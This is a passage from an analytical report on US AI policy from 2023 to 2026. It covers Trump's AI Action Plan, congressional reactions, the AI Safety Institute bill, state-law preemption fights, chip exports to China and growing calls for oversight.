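The plan also acknowledges that developers "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". It therefore recommends that the Pentagon's research agency lead a research programme to understand AI systems, keep them under control and make them harder to attack. The plan's strictest safety measure would require institutions with federal research funding to order synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that screen both orders and customers. The White House wanted this requirement enforced rather than left to voluntary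 promises.

AI developers, by contrast, could decline to work with CAISI and release their models anyway.

### The case for speed

China appears by name in only three passages of the plan, on Chinese models, the electricity grid and international standards bodies. Elsewhere the White House refers to "adversaries" and "rivals", but its argument for moving fast depends on competition with China throughout.

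According to the plan, "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military advantages. Having the best models would not be enough unless people and organisations used them. The White House said the main obstacle was slow adoption, especially in large organisations and fields such as health care, and called for a "try-first" culture. It also warned that American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China rapidly expanded its grid. It expected countries that could not buy American systems to buy from rivals and come to depend on them.

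If this is right, a delay in the United States weakens its position abroad, since each country that builds on Chinese technology becomes harder to win back. Microsoft's Brad Smith had similarly told senators in May, at a hearing Gold covered, that the race would go to whoever's technology was most widely adopted. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser, called winning "non-negotiable" in a statement from the White House (2025).

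### Objections and the White House's answers

Technology companies and business groups mostly praised the plan. The consumer group Public Citizen called it "a corporate giveaway" (Good Morning America, 2025). Axios' *Trump's AI Action Plan gives AI industry lots to smile about* described most of the plan as a green light for industry that passed over model safety, environmental risks, job losses and the concentration of wealth.

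That criticism is fair on the environment, where the plan proposes weaker reviews and dismisses "radical climate dogma". It is less fair on safety and jobs. Besides the testing and research, the plan includes retraining money and a new centre to study AI's effect on employment. Sacks responded in the White House statement that the administration had to "center American workers and avoid Orwellian uses of AI". Kratsios went further on testing, suggesting that Congress could give CAISI "statutory cover" for its long-term work. That would make CAISI harder for a later administration to close.

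Navrina Singh, chief executive of the AI governance company Credo AI, argued that America would lose to China if businesses and consumers did not trust its safety framework. The plan partly supports her argument, listing distrust and a lack of clear risk-management standards among the reasons for slow adoption. If these do slow adoption, some safety rules could speed up the spread of AI.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected to the rule on chatbot neutrality, calling it "an impossible, vague standard" that the administration could use for its own ideological ends. It added that the Supreme Court had barred the government from using its spending to control contractors' speech outside a contract. Sacks told reporters that contracts would require accuracy and truthfulness, and that of the biases the administration had in mind, "really DEI is the main one",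 according to Axios (2025). His remarks gave suppliers a better idea of what to avoid, but also strengthened the objection, because officials had promised neutrality and then singled out the ideas of one political side.

The plan also did not settle what it would mean to win. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, said at an Axios conference that America needed a "metric for winning" and that his was market share. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought that America's lead in chips might be its only remaining advantage and that selling chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* concluded that people could use the race to support almost any position on AI policy.

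By Krishnan's measure, an American chip sold in China counts as a success, while Amodei thinks it gives away the lead. The plan is closer to Amodei's position, because it describes denying adversaries advanced computing power as a matter of national security. Yet by the time of the conference, the administration was moving ahead with plans to let Nvidia and AMD sell some AI chips to China, with the government taking 15% of the revenue.

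## How Congress responded to Biden and to Trump

### Reactions to the 2023 order

At the signing ceremony for his AI order, Biden drew applause when he talked about pressing Congress to pass bills on privacy and protecting children, Axios reported. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, told reporters afterwards that the bipartisan group working on AI in Congress would meet Biden the next day. Schumer said AI was "about the hardest thing I've attempted to undertake legislating", because it was complicated, affected every part of society and kept changing.

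Some Democrats wanted to write the order's protections into law. Representative Yvette Clarke called on Congress to "codify these safeguards". The order's civil rights passages drew in part on a bill of hers, the Algorithmic Accountability Act. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, asked that the science agencies get enough money to do the work Biden had given them. She also wanted Congress to consider further rules against demonstrable harms.

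Republicans objected mainly to the burden on companies. At a subcommittee hearing two weeks later, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, criticised the order for departing from a "light touch and market-driven approach". According to FedScoop's *House Energy & Commerce Chair Critiques Biden’s AI Executive Order* (2023), she feared "unnecessary and duplicative regulatory burdens" but agreed with Biden that a comprehensive privacy law should come first. Doris Matsui, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, praised the order for making developers accountable. Congress did not pass a privacy law, although both parties wanted one.

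Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, blamed Biden for the lack of progress in Congress. After the Republican Party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, Thierer told Nextgov/FCW that the order had "quickly politicized this issue and derailed the bipartisan momentum for legislative action" (*Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order*). He thought Biden should have worked with Congress first.

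The timing does not fit Thierer's charge very well. Biden asked Congress for AI bills as he signed the order, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved seven the following year, some with Republican sponsors. Thierer's argument fits later events better. Once Republicans had promised to repeal the order, they had reason to distrust any bill that would make part of Biden's AI policy permanent, and one such bill failed for roughly that reason.

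### How Cruz stopped the AI Safety Institute bill

Biden's officials set up the AI Safety Institute without a statute, so a later administration could close it the same way. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, tried to write the institute into law with the Future of AI Innovation Act. He worked on the bill with the Democrats Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper.

Axios reported that Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, killed the bill in 2024, arguing that it was a way for the Biden administration to over-regulate AI. Cantwell later said that the committee's seven bills "got stuck in the lame duck", the weeks between an election and the start of a new Congress, and suggested that Cruz had not been ready to negotiate. Bills expire if they have not passed by the end of a Congress, so delay was enough to stop them.

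By February 2025, Cruz was chairman and Congress was in what Axios called a "holding pattern". Lawmakers did not know what Trump wanted, since his action plan was months away. His administration was also cutting the agencies that would carry out any new law. Staff at the institute and elsewhere in NIST, its parent agency, were bracing for dismissals. Officials were reviewing Biden's national security memos, including a directive that made the institute the main government contact for voluntary testing.

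Young held back his bill until the administration's plans were clear and offered to change the institute's name. In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had not reintroduced his own bill to rename the institute. Unnamed sources told Axios that Young and two other Republican senators, Mike Rounds and Jerry Moran, had pushed back against gutting the agency. Cruz's spokesman said the institute was built on an "alarmist notion that AI is 'unsafe'".

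Hickenlooper defended it on different grounds, warning that weakening NIST would "cede ground to China". Supporters of testing were already making this argument about China three months before opponents of regulation relied on it.

### The Senate hearing of 8 May 2025

Cruz's committee called four technology executives to a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race": Sam Altman of OpenAI, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, Michael Intrator of the cloud computing company CoreWeave, and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Gold reported in Axios' *AI leaders make their hands-off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025) that the executives pressed for "minimal regulation and maximum government support" so that the United States could stay ahead of China.

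Gold's main evidence of a change came from Altman, who two years earlier had asked lawmakers to regulate generative AI. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked him whether he now thought the industry could regulate itself. Altman replied that "some policy is good, but it's easy for it to go too far".

Altman was blunter elsewhere in the hearing. He said that making developers vet their systems before release would be "disastrous", and when asked about the milder idea of having NIST set standards, he said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*). Gold used neither remark, though both would have strengthened the story.

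Cruz repeatedly criticized European regulation, and voluntary guidelines as well, saying, "Standards is a code word for regulation." He promised a bill for a "regulatory sandbox", which would let companies try out products under relaxed rules, and compared it with the light regulation of the early internet. He also blamed Biden's order for inspiring similar efforts in state legislatures.

The Democrats mostly questioned the witnesses about Trump. They asked how his changing tariffs had affected the companies and whether cuts to federal research would hold AI back. Tammy Duckworth of Illinois asked if anyone could be confident that DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, would have spared the project that created the internet. Smith said the country should never take publicly funded research for granted. He also asked for chip export rules that would let American companies reach foreign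 markets first.

Cantwell accepted the goal of winning but wanted it to include standards. She told the committee that the bill on NIST's role was one "I think we still need to do", and warned that moving slowly could produce another Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company whose equipment American officials later wanted removed from networks. She also insisted that export controls were not a bargaining tool for trade talks.

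Gold wrote at the end of the story that it was a new day for AI companies in Washington, in which "safety, civil rights and moving slowly are out" and "beating China, dissing Europe and leading the world" are in.

The industry was also paying to spread the message. In the same newsletter, Gold reported on a television advertisement about the AI race with China from the American Edge Project, an advocacy group backed by Meta. The group, which had given the advertisement to Gold first, said it was spending a seven-figure sum.

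### How far Gold's conclusion holds

The conclusion accurately described the witnesses and the committee's chairman, but it fits Congress as a whole less well. The next item in that day's newsletter covered the TEST AI Act, a bill to have NIST and the Department of Energy set up a pilot programme for measuring and testing AI systems. Two of the bill's five sponsors, Marsha Blackburn and Jim Risch, were Republicans.

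Eleven days after the hearing, Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) names Cruz as the act's Senate sponsor. Cruz was willing to legislate against a specific harm, but his bill put the duty on people who publish the images and websites that host them, and did not require AI developers to test their models.

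That summer, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision from Trump's budget bill that would have blocked state AI laws. Cruz had tried to make states' federal internet grants depend on their AI rules. The vote was a heavy defeat for the industry's position, but it was not a vote for AI safety in particular, because some Republicans were protecting their states' grants and others were protecting states' right to make their own laws.

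Republicans such as Young and Blackburn supported testing, and almost every senator refused to override the states, but neither position amounted to support for compulsory federal testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a June report for lawmakers, found no federal law giving agencies broad powers over AI. It described the administration's focus as shifting from safety toward security, which is closer to what happened than saying safety was "out".

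Moderate Democrats were moving in the direction Gold described. On 24 July 2025, the day after the AI Action Plan appeared, the New Democrat Coalition, a centre-left group in the House, published a platform called "An Innovation Agenda". Axios' *Moderate Dems roll out AI strategy* (2025) says the platform includes tax credits for employers who retrain workers, more apprenticeships, research funding and a visa for company founders. The group recognised that Democrats had lost allies in Silicon Valley and was trying to win them back.

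Sam Liccardo, who represents part of Silicon Valley and helped lead the work, told Maria Curi that Trump's was "the most anti-innovation administration in American history". He cited immigration, tariffs and research cuts. He wanted Congress to speed up its own work "rather than pretending that we can slow down the rest of the world". He had also brought new members of both parties together with Altman to discuss "flexible" regulation and a federal standard that would preempt state laws.

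### The fight over state AI laws

The White House and its allies tried again to preempt state AI laws in November 2025, through the annual defence bill. Proposals ranged from language modelled on California's new AI law to a more limited override, according to Axios' *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws*. Senators Ed Markey and Elizabeth Warren urged fellow Democrats to oppose the whole bill if it included a moratorium on state laws, arguing that Democrats had the votes to decide the matter.

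In a letter dated 26 November, published by Rep. Doris Matsui's office (2025), House opponents of preemption rejected the idea that rules would end America's lead and wrote that "clear, trusted rules unlock innovation". Congress left preemption out of the defence bill despite pressure from Trump and the technology industry.

Trump acted alone on 11 December. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) describes what he told officials to do:

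- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court, including on the ground that they regulate commerce between states.
- The Commerce Secretary had to identify state laws that conflict with the order and, within 90 days, set conditions for states to receive the remaining money from a federal broadband programme.
- The White House would write recommendations for a federal law to preempt state rules.

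Axios introduced this as an order "to override state AI laws". That overstates it, because only a court, Congress or the state itself could remove a state law.

Trump defended the order by pointing to competition with China. "There's only going to be one winner here," he said. He said the winner would probably be the United States or China, and he thought America was ahead "by a lot". He added that companies could not seek 50 approvals from 50 states.

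Trump's supporters disagreed about it. Populists in his movement had offered the White House two alternative drafts that week, without success. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, told Gold in a text message that David Sacks had "face-planted twice on jamming AI Amnesty into must-pass legislation" and was now misleading the president. Bannon had taken a side in the dispute, but he let Gold use his name, and Congress had indeed rejected preemption twice.

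Markey introduced a bill, with ten co-sponsors, to stop the administration from spending federal money on Trump's AI order. In *Senate Dems fight back on Trump's AI order*, Axios expected little Republican support for the bill, even though many Republicans agreed that states should be able to regulate AI while there was no federal standard.

In March 2026, the White House published its promised recommendations in the four-page *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It asked Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens", create regulatory sandboxes, protect children, make technology companies pay for their extra energy demand, and ensure that security agencies had the technical capacity to understand frontier models. The White House did not attach a bill, and Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* concluded that the White House was staking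 out a position more than advancing legislation. House Republican leaders welcomed the framework, while dozens of House Democrats introduced a bill to repeal the December order.

In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, then released a bipartisan draft that would preempt certain state AI laws for three years and write existing federal programmes into law, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Within two weeks, 203 legislators from 42 states had signed a letter against the preemption clause. A Democrat from Massachusetts and a Republican from Ohio led the effort, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (Senator Michael Moore's office, 2026).

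### Chip sales to China

Most Republicans in Congress did not fight Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 AI chips in China, so beating China was probably not the overriding concern in Congress. In September 2025, Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* reported that China hawks were still raising concerns but had largely stopped short of challenging the president.

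Democrats wanted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to testify about the deal, but the effort failed because no Republican would join it, according to Warren's office. But John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chaired the House committee on China, did publicly oppose the H20 sales and offered Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick an alternative.

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, favoured restricting exports to China, but his GAIN AI Act did not do so directly. It would make American chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before foreign ones. Banks's spokesman said that the senator "trusts the president's judgment". An advocate at Americans for Responsible Innovation, a technology policy group, saw the bill as a way for Congress to regain some control without opposing Trump's H20 policy.

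Nvidia and the administration answered the hawks by arguing that Chinese companies that buy American chips come to rely on American technology instead of Huawei's. Republicans could accept that argument and still believe they were competing with China. But many of them had treated chip sales as a security threat, and the deference Axios described suggests that loyalty to Trump mattered too. In Congress, competition with China was a more effective argument against regulating companies than for restraining the president.

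### Calls for more oversight in 2026

After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in spring 2026, Senator Jim Banks began asking for more oversight of AI, again without criticising Trump. In a May letter, which his office published as *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (2026), he praised officials' handling of the new threats and urged a focused approach to national security risks. Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026) reported that in June he supported Trump's order on voluntary testing but wanted agencies to consider AI that could improve itself without human help.

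Democrats were more critical. Ted Lieu, a member of the House Democratic leadership, said in July that he could not think of any law with AI "guardrails" that House Republican leaders had passed since the term began, according to The Hill's *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (2026). The TAKE IT DOWN Act is arguably such a law, though it does not address the risks of frontier models. In August five Democratic senators questioned the administration's standards for judging those risks. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, called the standards "opaque".

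By mid-September the heads of the main AI companies appeared to agree on regulation, but members of Congress did not. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson was playing down his role and speaking of a "partnership" with the companies. OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical, saying the talks risked letting the industry police itself.

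On the same day, Gold reported on Representative Yassamin Ansari's letter to Trump, which called for "a coordinated international effort to establish a global framework" for AI. Other Democrats wanted Johnson to delay the coming recess until the House had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

Young wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio ten days later. He asked for formal discussions between the National Security Council, AI developers and cybersecurity experts, and warned of AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and electric grids. Gold (2026) was the first to report the letter, in *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*. "Oversight" is a strong word for the talks Young requested, which would inform officials without giving them new power over developers.

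Trump was meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, that day, and members of both parties saw a chance to work with China on AI. The Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan House group, called for the two countries to coordinate on testing and on reporting AI incidents. Cantwell and 16 colleagues wanted a formal agreement on guardrails, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. These lawmakers wanted to agree on rules with China, the country the executives had cited in May 2025 as the reason to avoid rules.

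The next morning, Gold (2026) wrote in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that the administration and its allies were "lonely" in wanting AI to accelerate without government ground rules. Semafor labelled the piece as Gold's view. Gold had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the hearing sixteen months earlier, but the letters from both parties support the 2026 view. Lawmakers risk little by writing letters, however, and the White House still had allies in Congress. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reported that two senior House Republicans urged Trump in November to back cheaper American models against Chinese competition.

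Congress has still not passed a broad AI law. In September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate but no quick way to pass a law. In October, Democrats were still asking to see the administration's testing framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Two weeks later, a leaked bill from Anthropic put the company on the defensive (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, as Young's did two years earlier.
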